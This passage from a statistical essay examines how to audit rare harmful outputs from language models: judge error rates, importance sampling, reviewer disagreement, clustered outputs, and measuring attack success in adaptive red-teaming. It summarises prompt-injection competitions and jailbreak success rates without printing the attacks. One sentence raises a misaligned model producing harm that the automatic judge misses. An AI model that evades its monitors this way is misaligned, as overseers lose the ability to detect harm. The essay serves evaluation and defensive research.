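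Zhou and colleagues give a bound for tests that bet on judge-corrected labels, as in the previous section. Their bound is for showing that a rate is high, but it can be adapted to showing that a rate is low. The corrected value averages *p*, so with a stake of λ against a limit of *d*, the logarithm of the gambler's wealth grows on average by at most λ(d − p) per draw.

The stake λ is also limited. Labelling some outputs more often means labelling others less often, so under any design there is an output that would produce a value of at least 100% if it were harmful. To avoid going into debt on that output, the gambler has to keep λ at or below 1/(1 − d). Reaching 20 dollars therefore takes about

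3 × (1 − d)/(d − p) draws,

which is again 1,190 for the invented pool.

This bound covers only tests of this type that draw with replacement and meet the three conditions in the previous section. It counts draws, and an output drawn twice needs only one label. The formal theorem about the average number of draws is slightly weaker, with a constant of 2.3 instead of 3 at the 5% level. The elementary argument needs none of these conditions.

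### Ways round the limit

The proof of this limit allows any output to be harmful, so an auditor can get by with fewer labels by ruling out harm in some outputs. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates the reduction for software. Showing by testing alone that a program fails at most once in a billion runs takes about three billion runs without a failure. If a mathematical proof rules out failure on all inputs except a share *w*, only that share needs testing, and the number of runs falls to 3*w*/*d*, where *d* is the maximum failure rate, here one in a billion.

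Auditors can rarely prove anything about free text, but some pools contain many identical outputs. Suppose 600,000 of a million outputs were the same refusal, word for word, and the definition of harm depended only on the text. Reading it once would settle all 600,000, and clearing the pool at 0.1% would take about 1,200 clean labels instead of 2,995.

A more general way to need fewer labels is to know the judge's sensitivity. If the auditor of the invented pool knew that the judge catches 80% of harmful outputs, they could calculate the harm rate by multiplying the harmful share of the flagged outputs by 1%, the share of all outputs flagged, and dividing by 0.8. The rate would be below 0.5% as long as fewer than 40% of the flagged outputs were harmful. Since the true share is 20%, an auditor using the best bet could show that the rate is below 0.5% after about 33 labels on average, all on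 flagged outputs.

The number of labels needed rises quickly if the judge's sensitivity is less certain. If the auditor knew only that it was at least 60%, the harmful share of the flags would have to be below 30%, which takes about 116 labels to show. If it could be as low as 40%, no number of labels on flagged outputs would suffice, because the judge might have missed enough harm for the pool to reach the limit.

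### Measuring the judge's sensitivity

Sensitivity is a share of harmful outputs, so measuring it requires a collection of outputs that people have labelled harmful. If the true figure is 80%, showing that it is at least 60% takes about 33 of them on average. Estimating it to within 5 percentage points takes about 246. (This test and the one on the flagged outputs can each keep the full 5%, as in the intersection-union test described earlier.)

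One output in 401 in the pool is harmful, so finding these 33 harmful outputs there by random sampling would take about 13,000 labels, defeating the aim of using few labels. The flagged outputs can't supply them either, because the judge has by definition caught every harmful output there. In practice, the 33 harmful outputs have to come from somewhere else, such as audits of earlier models.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, build a test on measured error rates. They convert the limit on the harmful-output rate into a limit on the share of outputs the judge flags:

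limit on flags = f + (s − f) × d,

where *s* is the sensitivity and *f* the false-positive rate. For the invented pool and a limit of 0.5%, this gives 1.2%, and the judge flags 1%. The test then lowers this threshold to allow for uncertainty in the two error rates, whose variance is

d² × s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − d)² × f(1 − f)/n₀,

with n₁ labelled harmful outputs and n₀ labelled harmless ones.

For rare harm, d² is so small that most of the uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate. An auditor who used a judge with a random set of human labels would need about 6,500 labels for an even chance of clearing the invented pool, compared with 1,800 for a simple random sample without a judge. Labelling the flagged outputs directly takes far fewer labels because the auditor then doesn't need the false-positive rate.

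Feng and colleagues use the term "oracle gap" for what is lost by having to estimate the judge's error rates. Their main illustration uses 100 human labels and a limit of 25%, which is far above the rates of rare harms. They describe their control of false clearance as a finite-sample guarantee, but their theorem allows an additional error that shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels, including the number of harmful ones. With 33 harmful outputs, that error may not be small. They also warn that their normal approximation may lose precision when failures are rare.

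### Why the measurement may not transfer

If the harmful outputs come from an earlier model, the auditor must assume that the judge misses the same share of the new model's harmful outputs. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changing the style of the outputs could raise a safety judge's miss rate by up to 24 percentage points on the same dataset. If the sensitivity in an audit were 56% instead of the assumed 80%, the true rate in a pool estimated at 0.25% would be 0.36%.

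*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges validated on one model's outputs are less accurate on other models' outputs, because the language differs. Accuracy also varied between content categories, and smaller models' outputs were slightly harder to judge. A judge may therefore miss most of the harm in one category even if its sensitivity across the whole pool is high.

The auditor could check the assumption by labeling the new model's unflagged outputs, but showing that the judge missed few harmful ones takes the N₀/m labels that the assumption was meant to save. A measured sensitivity is most useful when the auditor has independent reason to expect it to carry over, for example when the new model is a minor update with the same writing style.

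### What a clean result proves

Kaur of APIsec Research Labs calculates the probability that a model produces no harmful output during a test at different harm rates. The results in the table assume that prompts are independent and scoring is correct.

| True harm rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
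| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100. A clean result on AdvBench is strong evidence against a harm rate of 1%, but a model with a rate of 0.1% would pass more often than not. The 95% upper bound after 520 clean prompts is 0.57%.

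Kaur describes the mathematics as elementary, and every entry in the table is (1 − p)ⁿ. A developer can use this formula to work out before a test what a clean result would show. Scoring errors weaken that evidence. If the judge misses a fifth of harmful outputs, a model with a 1% harm rate would appear clean on 520 prompts 1.5% of the time instead of 0.5%.

A second calculation shows how much clean prompts should change our belief about whether the harm rate is p or p/2. It uses these two rates because safety reports often include claims that a rate has been halved. Each clean prompt multiplies the odds of the higher rate by (1 − p)/(1 − p/2). The next table gives the number of clean prompts needed to reduce those odds by a given factor.

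| Reduction in the odds of the higher rate | 1% against 0.5% | 0.1% against 0.05% | 0.01% against 0.005% | 0.001% against 0.0005% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| 10 times | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| 100 times | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

If the two rates seemed equally likely at first, reducing the odds of the higher one by a factor of two leaves it with a probability of one in three. The factor an auditor should require depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur gives the example of a regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. Starting from even odds, this regulator needs the bottom row.

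A single harmful output can be evidence for the higher or the lower of two possible rates, depending on which rates are compared. In a test of 520 prompts, one harmful output raises the odds that the rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% by a factor of about 1.5. But it lowers the odds that the rate is 1% rather than 0.5% by a factor of almost seven, because at a rate of 1% we would expect about five harmful outputs.

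With at most 100,000 prompts, finding no harmful outputs can't halve the odds of a harm rate below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that developers should stop enlarging benchmarks for such harms and use other kinds of evidence. The 3/d limit supports this conclusion for human labels, but it doesn't settle whether better sampling could reduce the number of outputs a model has to generate.

### Sampling from a riskier model

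Importance sampling is an old statistical method for estimating rare events. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply it to the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a particular prompt. They draw answers from a modified version of the model that is more likely to produce harm, then correct for the difference:

estimate = average of [harm × (probability under the original model / probability under the modified model)].

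Harm is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Both probabilities can be calculated because a language model assigns a probability to every piece of text.

Suppose the original model answers harmfully once in 10,000 times and the modified one does so once in ten. On average, 500 answers from the original model would include 0.05 harmful ones, so the estimated rate would almost always be zero. The same number of answers from the modified model would include 50 on average. If each of these 50 is 1,000 times less likely under the original model, it gets a weight of 0.001, and the estimated rate for the original model is 50 × 0.001/500, or one in 10,000.

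In practice the ratio varies between answers. If the original model gives an answer much more often than the modified model does, that answer gets a very large weight, which is the same problem that small labelling probabilities caused earlier. Angell and colleagues limit this problem by mixing the two models and choosing the version that should give the least variable estimates.

The experiments covered five small open models and 313 harmful requests, with an automatic judge scoring every answer. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave its most likely response, but answered 74% harmfully at least once in 10,000 attempts. Importance sampling matched the estimates from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

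The comparison is weakest for the rarest harms. At a probability of one in 10,000, the 10,000 direct samples contain one harmful answer on average, so the reference figure is very uncertain. The plot also leaves out requests for which direct sampling found no harm.

The estimates were very sensitive to wording. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability rose from about one in a million to 19% after an ordinary paraphrase. An accurate estimate for one prompt can therefore be far off for other wordings of the same request.

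### Copying promising answers

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use a method that doesn't need the second model. It starts many answers with equal weights and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to end in harm. It copies answers in promising groups and drops some in the others, adjusting the weights so that each group's total stays the same. The estimate is the total weight of the answers that end up harmful, and it is right on average no matter how poor the grouping is.

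In a test with a small story-writing model, the best version estimated a rate of 1.29 in 100,000 on average, close to the reference of 1.24. It needed 2.16 times fewer samples than direct sampling for the same precision, but a version that grouped answers only by the judge's score needed more than twice as many. The close match is partly luck, since the reference comes from about 13 harmful stories in a million and has a standard error of 28%. Individual runs of the best version also typically had errors larger than the probability itself.

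In the same test, the estimates from Angell and colleagues' method varied more between runs than direct sampling would have. The method's tenfold saving evidently does not hold for every model and task.

Liu and colleagues also tested six categories of harmful requests on two larger models, with 1,024 samples per run. Their main results cover three of the categories on Llama-3.1-8B, where their estimates were off by 14% to 26%, averaged over five runs, compared with 31% to 129% for Angell and colleagues' method. But harm was not very rare here, with probabilities from 0.25% to 3.8%. Direct sampling with the same number of answers would typically have been off by 7% to 28%, so the new method shows no clear advantage.

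A more distinctive benefit of the weighted ensemble is that its samples can be reused when the definition of harm changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the score at which a story counted as toxic and reused the old samples. At the lowest threshold, the estimates from the two methods that draw from a modified distribution fell about 60% below the reference. The weighted ensemble's estimates differed from the reference by only 1% to 14%, because its samples came from the original model and were not tailored to the first definition.

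### Human labels are still needed

Both methods reduce the number of samples needed from a model, but an automatic judge decides which samples are harmful. The methods therefore estimate the probability that the judge classifies an answer as harmful. If a model caused harm once in 10,000 answers, the hypothetical judge's false-positive rate of 0.8% would make it appear to do so about 81 times in 10,000, however precise the sampling was.

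People can correct false alarms with fairly little work by reading the answers that the judge called harmful, about 50 in the ideal example above. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that a capable misaligned model might produce harm that the judge doesn't recognise, which is a harder problem.

Having people label every sampled answer would remove the judge's errors but not the 3/d limit. All possible answers can be divided into 1/d groups, each with probability *d* under the original model. Under the modified model, the groups' probabilities also add up to 1, so at least one group has probability *d* or less. If the harm is in that group, *n* samples miss it with probability at least (1 − d)ⁿ. To rule out a probability of one in 10,000 without assuming anything about where the harm is, people would again have to read about 30,000 answers.

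## Wrong labels and outputs that are not independent

The label counts so far depend on two assumptions, that reviewers are always right and that each label is independent of the others. Kim states the first assumption explicitly, treating human ratings as the gold standard. Either assumption can fail even if nobody is trying to defeat the audit.

### False alarms by reviewers

Reviewers have a sensitivity and a specificity, just as the judge does. The share of outputs that they label harmful is

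observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Suppose reviewers catch every harmful output in the invented pool but wrongly label 0.5% of the harmless ones as harmful. The observed rate is about 0.75%, three times the true rate of 0.2495%. Extra labels only narrow the interval around the wrong figure. The auditor also can't show that the rate is below 0.5%, because even a pool with no harmful outputs would have an observed rate of 0.5%.

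Missed harm distorts the estimate much less than false alarms do. If reviewers overlook a tenth of the harmful outputs and raise no false alarms, the observed rate is 0.22%. The auditor should still allow for missed harm, because it can let an unsafe pool pass, whereas false alarms make safe pools fail. If reviewers catch only 80% of harmful outputs, clearing a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,740 clean labels instead of 2,995.

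### Reviewing the positives again

Under Neyman allocation, a wrong label changes the estimate most when it is among the unflagged outputs, where each label carries the most weight. One harmless output wrongly labelled harmful among the 2,220 unflagged outputs in the sample raises the estimate by 0.045 percentage points, or 18% of the true rate. In the human check by Bonás and colleagues, changing one label among the responses that the judge classed as compliant would move the estimated harmful share by 3.6 percentage points.

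Sequential tests are just as sensitive to wrong labels. In the bet on corrected labels described earlier, wrongly labeling a harmless, unflagged output as harmful reduces the gambler's wealth as much as a real find does. At the same stake, the gambler's wealth would stop growing on average if reviewers mislabeled about one harmless output in a thousand.

Checking the mistakes that matter most takes little extra reading. With a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, reviewers would label about 12 of the 2,220 unflagged outputs harmful, 11 of them wrongly. A second reviewer can read all 12, and a third can settle any disagreements. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, this cuts the false-alarm rate to about 0.005% and takes roughly 23 extra readings.

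The reviewers' mistakes may well not be independent. If the definition of harm is unclear about, say, fiction that describes a crime, a second reviewer may misread it in the same way as the first. The second reviewer should not know which outputs the first one labelled harmful, so the auditor should mix in some that the first reviewer passed. The auditor also has to decide on the second review in advance, because checking the positives only when the pool is about to fail would favour clearance.

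A second review of the positives can't recover harm that the first reviewer missed. Rereading the unflagged outputs labeled clean would be a poor use of time, since the reviewed unflagged outputs include only about one harmful one. Rereading the flagged outputs labeled clean is a better way to measure the miss rate. If reviewers miss a tenth of the harm, about eight of the 400 flagged outputs will be wrongly labeled clean. But the miss rate may be higher for unflagged outputs, because harm that the judge overlooked may also be harder for people to see.

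### Correcting for known error rates

If the auditor knows how often reviewers err, solving the formula above for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes it for automatic judges, and Choi and colleagues used the same idea in their test of judge corrections. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes that the corrected estimate is unbiased when the error rates are known. In the example, the correction turns the observed 0.75% back into 0.25%.

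But the correction subtracts one small number from another. If the true false-alarm rate is 0.5% but the auditor assumes 0.7%, the corrected estimate is 0.05%, and if the auditor assumes 0.3%, it is 0.45%. Any assumed rate above 0.75% gives a negative estimate. Measuring the false-alarm rate to within 0.1 percentage point would take about 19,100 outputs known to be harmless, twice as many as the simple random sample.

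Even when the error rates are known exactly, the false alarms add noise. A simple random sample would need about 28,800 labels, instead of 9,560, for a margin of plus or minus 0.1 percentage point.

The corrected estimate also becomes unstable when reviewers or judges are poor. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites Lang and Reiczigel's result that the variance of this estimate grows as 1/J², where J is the denominator in the formula above. J is 0.995 for the reviewers in the example, so the variance hardly increases. If J were 0.5, the variance would be four times as large. When harm is rare, removing false alarms with a second review is usually better than subtracting an estimate of them.

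### How much reviewers disagree

Published studies usually report Cohen's kappa, which rescales the agreement between two reviewers so that 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Reported kappas vary widely. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), two people labelled responses to harmful requests as safe or unsafe and agreed on 182 of 183, with a kappa of 0.963. The two annotators of *SalamahBench* (2026), an Arabic safety benchmark, agreed on 94.4% of 500 items, with a kappa of 0.82.

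Agents that operate a phone seem harder to judge. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), two experts decided whether an agent had acted safely, acted unsafely or simply failed at the task. They agreed on 85% of 40 borderline cases, with a kappa of 0.748. On a set of 158 more typical cases, the 95% interval for kappa was 0.69 to 0.87.

In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated each response on a five-point scale. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure of agreement for any number of reviewers, was 0.799 overall but ranged from 0.818 for GPT-4o's responses to 0.534 for Claude Sonnet 3.5's. Preparation may improve agreement. The three labellers in *Code Red!* (2025) first discussed the labels, extended the definitions and chose examples. They then reached an alpha of 0.95 on 1,000 responses.

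None of these figures gives the auditor the false-alarm rate among harmless outputs. If two reviewers each had the 0.5% rate in the example and made independent mistakes, they would agree on 99% of the invented pool but have a kappa of only 0.33. On a sample in which half the outputs were harmful, the same reviewers would have a kappa of 0.99. Reviewers can therefore have a very high kappa on a benchmark full of harmful responses and still produce an observed rate three times too high in a pool where harm is rare. Small samples also leave the disagreement rate uncertain, since one disagreement in 183 gives a 95% upper bound of about 2.6%.

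*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites earlier research showing that disagreement between people isn't always noise that better labelling could remove. If people who have read the same definition still disagree about whether an output is harmful, the auditor has to specify whose verdict counts, for example the majority of a panel, because otherwise the true rate has no fixed meaning.

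### More outputs or more reviewers?

Using several reviewers per output leaves money for fewer outputs. Suppose *K* reviewers read each of *N* outputs, and the auditor averages all their verdicts. With independent mistakes, the variance is

variance = (variance between outputs + variance between reviewers of the same output / K) / N.

For a fixed budget of N × K readings, the variance is smallest when K = 1. In the example, reading each output three times would give about 66% more variance than reading three times as many outputs once each. Averaging also wouldn't remove the false alarms. A majority vote would remove most of them, but three votes on each of 9,560 outputs would take about 28,700 readings. Reviewers would need only about 9,680 readings if one read every output, a second read only the positives, and a third read those the two disagree on.

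Some recent research seems to recommend the opposite. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) simulated comparisons between a model that reproduced the pattern of human ratings and one that deviated from it. On every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer in total were enough to tell the models apart by at least one measure, almost always with more than ten ratings per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 ratings per item could be worthwhile.

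These studies compare two models to see which is closer to human opinion, and many of their measures use the whole spread of opinion on each item, which a single rating can't show. A harmful-output rate doesn't depend on that spread once the auditor has decided what counts as harmful. For ranking systems, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating *n* documents once each gave more stable results than rating half as many twice each.

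An auditor can also vary the number of reviewers by output. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) suggests assigning more reviewers to items likely to divide opinion and fewer to items with strong consensus. Its predictions of disagreement correlated moderately with observed disagreement, so they would miss some contested outputs.

Each reviewer normally labels many outputs, and a strict reviewer is strict on all of them. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) shows that ignoring this shared strictness makes a comparison look more reliable than it is. In one dataset of social media comments, the same people rated all 20 comments in a batch. When the simulation kept these batches together, the number of ratings needed to tell two models apart by accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500.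 One rating per comment was still the best choice for measuring accuracy.

### Outputs that come in groups

Outputs can be related in the same way as labels from one reviewer. A pool may contain several responses to each prompt, or paraphrases of the same request. If the auditor labels whole groups of *m* outputs, the variance is larger than for the same number of separately drawn outputs by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

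design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here ρ is the correlation between two labels from the same group. When harm is rare, ρ is roughly the chance that an output is harmful given that another from its group is. The auditor can estimate ρ by taking each harmful output found and labelling the others in its group.

Suppose the invented pool consists of ten responses to each of 100,000 prompts, and the auditor labels all ten responses to each prompt drawn. The table shows roughly how many labels the auditor needs for a precision of plus or minus 0.1 percentage point.

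| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Labels | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9,560 | 956 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 18,200 | 1,820 |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 35,400 | 3,540 |

This penalty doesn't apply if an auditor draws individual outputs at random from the whole pool and makes a claim only about that pool. It does apply if the claim extends to new prompts, because responses to the same prompt give little information about other prompts.

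For this reason, Bonás and colleagues warn against confusing the number of observations with the number of independently written tasks. Their 194,400 trials come from 108 scenarios. The design effect can be large. In one part of their study, the harmful-action rate was 9.92% over roughly 2,730 trials. If the trials were independent, the margin of error would be about 1.1 percentage points. Allowing for differences between the 30 models, they give an interval from 4.62% to 16.32%, which implies a design effect of about 27.

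They calculated that interval by treating each model's trials as a cluster. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* similarly clustered trials by harmful behaviour, but used a bootstrap. A program draws whole clusters at random with replacement, recalculates the rate, and repeats this thousands of times to see how much the rate varies. The bootstrap fails when the auditor has found no harm, because every repetition then gives a rate of zero.

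Kaur's calculations for clean tests also require approximately independent trials. A model that responds harmfully to 1% of requests would pass a test of 520 independent prompts 0.5% of the time. If the prompts were instead ten paraphrases each of 52 requests, and the model always treated paraphrases alike, it would pass 59% of the time. Experiments by Angell and colleagues showed that models treat real paraphrases less uniformly than that.

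### Per prompt or per response?

With several responses per prompt, the auditor also has to choose whether to count the prompts that led to a harmful response or the harmful responses themselves. Anthropic tested Claude 2 on 328 harmful prompts before releasing it in 2023, and Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s Claude 2 Is a Faster, Kinder, More Constricted Version* reported that four of them (1.2%) led to a response judged harmful. The article doesn't give the number of responses per prompt, which is needed to calculate the rate per response.

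Suppose there were five responses to each of the 328 prompts, or 1,640 in all. If each of the four prompts produced one harmful response, the rate per response would be 0.24%. If all five responses to each of those four prompts were harmful, the rate would be 1.2%, and treating the 1,640 responses as independent would give a 95% interval from about 0.75% to 1.9%. That interval is too narrow, because 328 prompts justify only an interval from about 0.3% to 3.1%.

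The rate per response describes how often harm appears when people ask once, while the rate per prompt describes how often someone who keeps trying will succeed. The rate per prompt therefore depends on the number of tries. A prompt with a 20% chance of a harmful response each time will produce at least one in 67% of tests with five tries, and in 89% with ten. A rate per prompt means little without that number. (If an attacker changes the prompt after each failure, the unit has to be the whole campaign.)

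### Stopping early with grouped outputs

In a sequential test, grouping several responses under each prompt can break the guarantee against false clearance. Suppose one prompt in a thousand produces ten harmful responses and the others produce none, so the true rate is exactly 0.1%. An auditor who labels the ten responses to each prompt in turn and bets on zero harm would clear the pool after 2,995 clean labels. Those labels come from only 300 prompts, and all 300 are clean with probability 74%, so the risk of false clearance is 74% instead of 5%. The odds on each label are no longer fair, because after labeling the first response to a prompt the auditor can predict the other nine.

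The auditor can fix this by drawing whole groups at random and placing one bet per group, on the share of its outputs that are harmful. If the true rate equals the limit, that share equals the limit on average, so the bet is fair however correlated the outputs within a group are. If the groups differ in size, the auditor can draw each with probability proportional to its size.

Clearing the 0.1% limit would then take 2,995 clean prompts, or nearly 30,000 labels. Labelling one randomly chosen response to each prompt gives the same guarantee with a tenth of the labels. Labelling whole groups is worthwhile only when reviewers spend much of their time reading material that the outputs share. Suppose a long prompt takes four minutes to read and each response takes one. Ten responses to one prompt take 14 minutes, while ten responses to different prompts take 50. For estimating a rate, the two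 approaches are then about equally efficient when the correlation between responses to the same prompt is 0.3, and labelling whole groups is better when it is lower.

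## Adaptive red-teaming: which assumptions fail

Red-teaming means attacking a model to find out what harm it could do in the wrong hands. The attackers may be people or other AI models, and they usually adapt, reading each response before deciding what to try next. Developers often summarise the results as an attack success rate. The methods described so far assume a fixed pool, known labelling probabilities, outcomes that don't change, and an average as the target. Adaptive red-teaming can break all four assumptions, so intervals calculated with these methods may not be valid for an attack success rate, even though it looks like a harmful-output rate.

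### How each assumption fails

An adaptive attacker creates the pool of attempts while sampling from it. If the fortieth attempt works, the next sixty may be variations on it, and if it fails, the attacker will try something else. Two equally skilled attackers would therefore produce different sets of attempts with different success rates. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 271,588 attempts to mislead 13 AI models through material such as emails and web pages. Participants could reuse a strategy that had worked on one model against the others. Against several models, successes became more frequent between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found an effective strategy and kept using it.

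Weighted estimates require knowing each prompt's probability of being labelled, but nobody knows the chance that a human attacker will think of a particular prompt. The auditor therefore can't correct for the attacker's preference for prompts that seem likely to work.

Outcomes change when the developer patches the model during the audit. Suppose reviewers label 2,995 random outputs from the invented pool and find seven harmful ones, and the developer then corrects the model's responses to those seven prompts. If the auditor now counts those seven as clean, all 2,995 labels are clean and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1%. But 2,488 harmful outputs remain, so the rate is still 0.2488%. This procedure would clear any pool, however harmful. After a patch, the auditor needs a new random sample of the patched model's outputs.

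A new model version has the same effect on a larger scale. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in one test, the success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Claude Opus 5. A rate pooled across the two versions would describe neither. Even without a patch, the same attack may work once and fail the next time. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the same models, many failed.

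Finally, the average success rate is a poor quantity to estimate when an attacker needs to succeed only once. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition in which about 1.8 million attempts produced some 62,000 successes, or 3.4%. Yet attackers got each of the 22 models to commit every type of violation the organisers had targeted. In the later competition, only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but those successes covered 13 of the 37 scenarios.

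### A rate needs a threat model

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that an attack success rate estimates a definite quantity only relative to a stated threat model. A threat model has three parts: a definition of success, a distribution of goals (the harmful requests that attackers might make), and the conditions of the attack, such as how many attempts attackers get and what they know about the model. The paper also points out that, despite its name, the rate usually counts the goals that attackers achieved, not the individual attacks that worked. The rate therefore rises with the number of attempts, as does the rate per prompt in the previous section.

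If an attack has a 1% chance of success per attempt, the probability that it succeeds at least once in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Both 1% and 63% are correct success rates for this attack.

Chouldechova and colleagues found that a published comparison of two attack methods had given one method 392 responses per goal and the other only one. The reported success rates were 89% and 31%, respectively. With 392 independent attempts, even a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes a 98% chance of at least one success, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better.

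They then tested how much repeated sampling alone could explain. For each of 100 harmful requests, they collected 49 responses from two Llama 2 chat models under each of 49 settings. The success rate for a single response stayed at about 20%, except at the highest temperatures (a setting that controls how random the responses are). But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature.

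This can happen because an average doesn't show how the chance of success varies between requests. If one request in five always succeeded and the others never did, the success rate would be 20% after one attempt and still 20% after 49. If every request had a 20% chance on each attempt, the average after one attempt would also be 20%, but almost every request would succeed within 49 attempts. At higher temperatures, more requests had a small chance of success instead of almost none.

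In another experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. An earlier study reported 31% for a single response to the unaltered requests and 88% for the best of 17 attack methods with about 50 attempts, though most of the methods scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so their figures are not strictly comparable. A developer who reports success over many attempts should therefore also report the result of repeating the unaltered request.

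The formula for independent attempts poorly predicts how often an actual attacker will succeed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for one, ten and 100 attempts. The last column of the table shows what those rates would be if each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success.

| Attempts | Reported success rate | Rate with equal, independent chances |
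|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The gap at 100 attempts suggests that some targets were much harder to attack than others. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports a similar pattern. Making 25 attempts at each of five tasks raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, the rate would have risen to almost 100%. An auditor who wants the success rate for 100 attempts therefore has to measure it by making 100 attempts.

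Attack success rates also depend on the test conditions. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200.

The success rate also depends on how it is calculated when attackers make more attempts at some goals than at others. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, distinguishes between pooling all attempts and averaging the success rates of individual cases. Suppose an attacker succeeds in nine of ten attempts at one goal and in none of 90 at another. The pooled rate is 9%, the average over goals is 45%, and the share of goals achieved is 50%. Attackers tend to make more attempts at harder goals, which lowers the pooled rate.

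### When the judge or the goals are wrong

Judge errors can make two equally vulnerable models look different, even when the judge is equally accurate on both. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on each model truly succeed half the time, and the judge labels about 80% of each model's responses correctly. Yet the expected success rate based on the judge's labels is 46% for one model and 60% for the other. These figures imply that the judge has a sensitivity of 76% and a false-positive rate of 16% on the first model's responses, compared with 90% and 30% on the second's.

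In one published case, the choice of judge reversed the ranking of two models. With a rule-based judge, an attack succeeded 24% of the time against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) warns that inconsistent ways of evaluating harm make safety claims harder to compare.

Repeated attempts also produce more false alarms from the judge. The judge in the invented pool wrongly flags 0.8% of harmless outputs. If its mistakes were independent, a perfectly safe model would have about a 96% chance of appearing to fail at least once in 392 attempts. Reviewers should therefore confirm any attack success that counts towards such a rate.

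The requests themselves may also not be harmful. Ten of the 160 requests above were about political activities, and the earlier study reported success rates of over 80% for this category against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests with OpenAI's usage policy and concluded that complying would clearly break the policy for one request, be borderline for seven, and be clearly acceptable for two. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

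### One campaign is one trial

Kaur deals with the dependence between attempts by counting each campaign as one trial, even if an expert makes a hundred attempts and bases each on the results so far. A second trial starts again with a different operator or random seed and no shared information. *Cortex* also counts an adaptive attack with several passes as a single trial with a fixed budget.

Suppose 20 independent campaigns of 100 attempts each all fail. If the auditor treated the 2,000 attempts as independent, the 95% upper bound on the success rate per attempt would be 0.15%. Treating each campaign as one trial gives an upper bound of about 14% on the chance that a new campaign will succeed. Lowering that bound to 5% would take 59 campaigns, all of them failures.

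What a failed campaign says about safety depends on how often the same procedure would succeed against an unsafe model, a probability that Kaur calls q₁, and against a safe one, q₀. After *n* independent failures, the evidence for safety is

bits = n × log₂[(1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁)].

Each bit halves the odds that the model is unsafe. Kaur's examples are illustrative and not measurements of real attacks.

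| Success against unsafe models (q₁) | Success against safe models (q₀) | Failed campaigns | Evidence in bits | Odds of an unsafe model divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 3.17 | 9 |
| 90% | 85% | 5 | 2.92 | 7.6 |
| 90% | 90% | any number | 0 | 1 |

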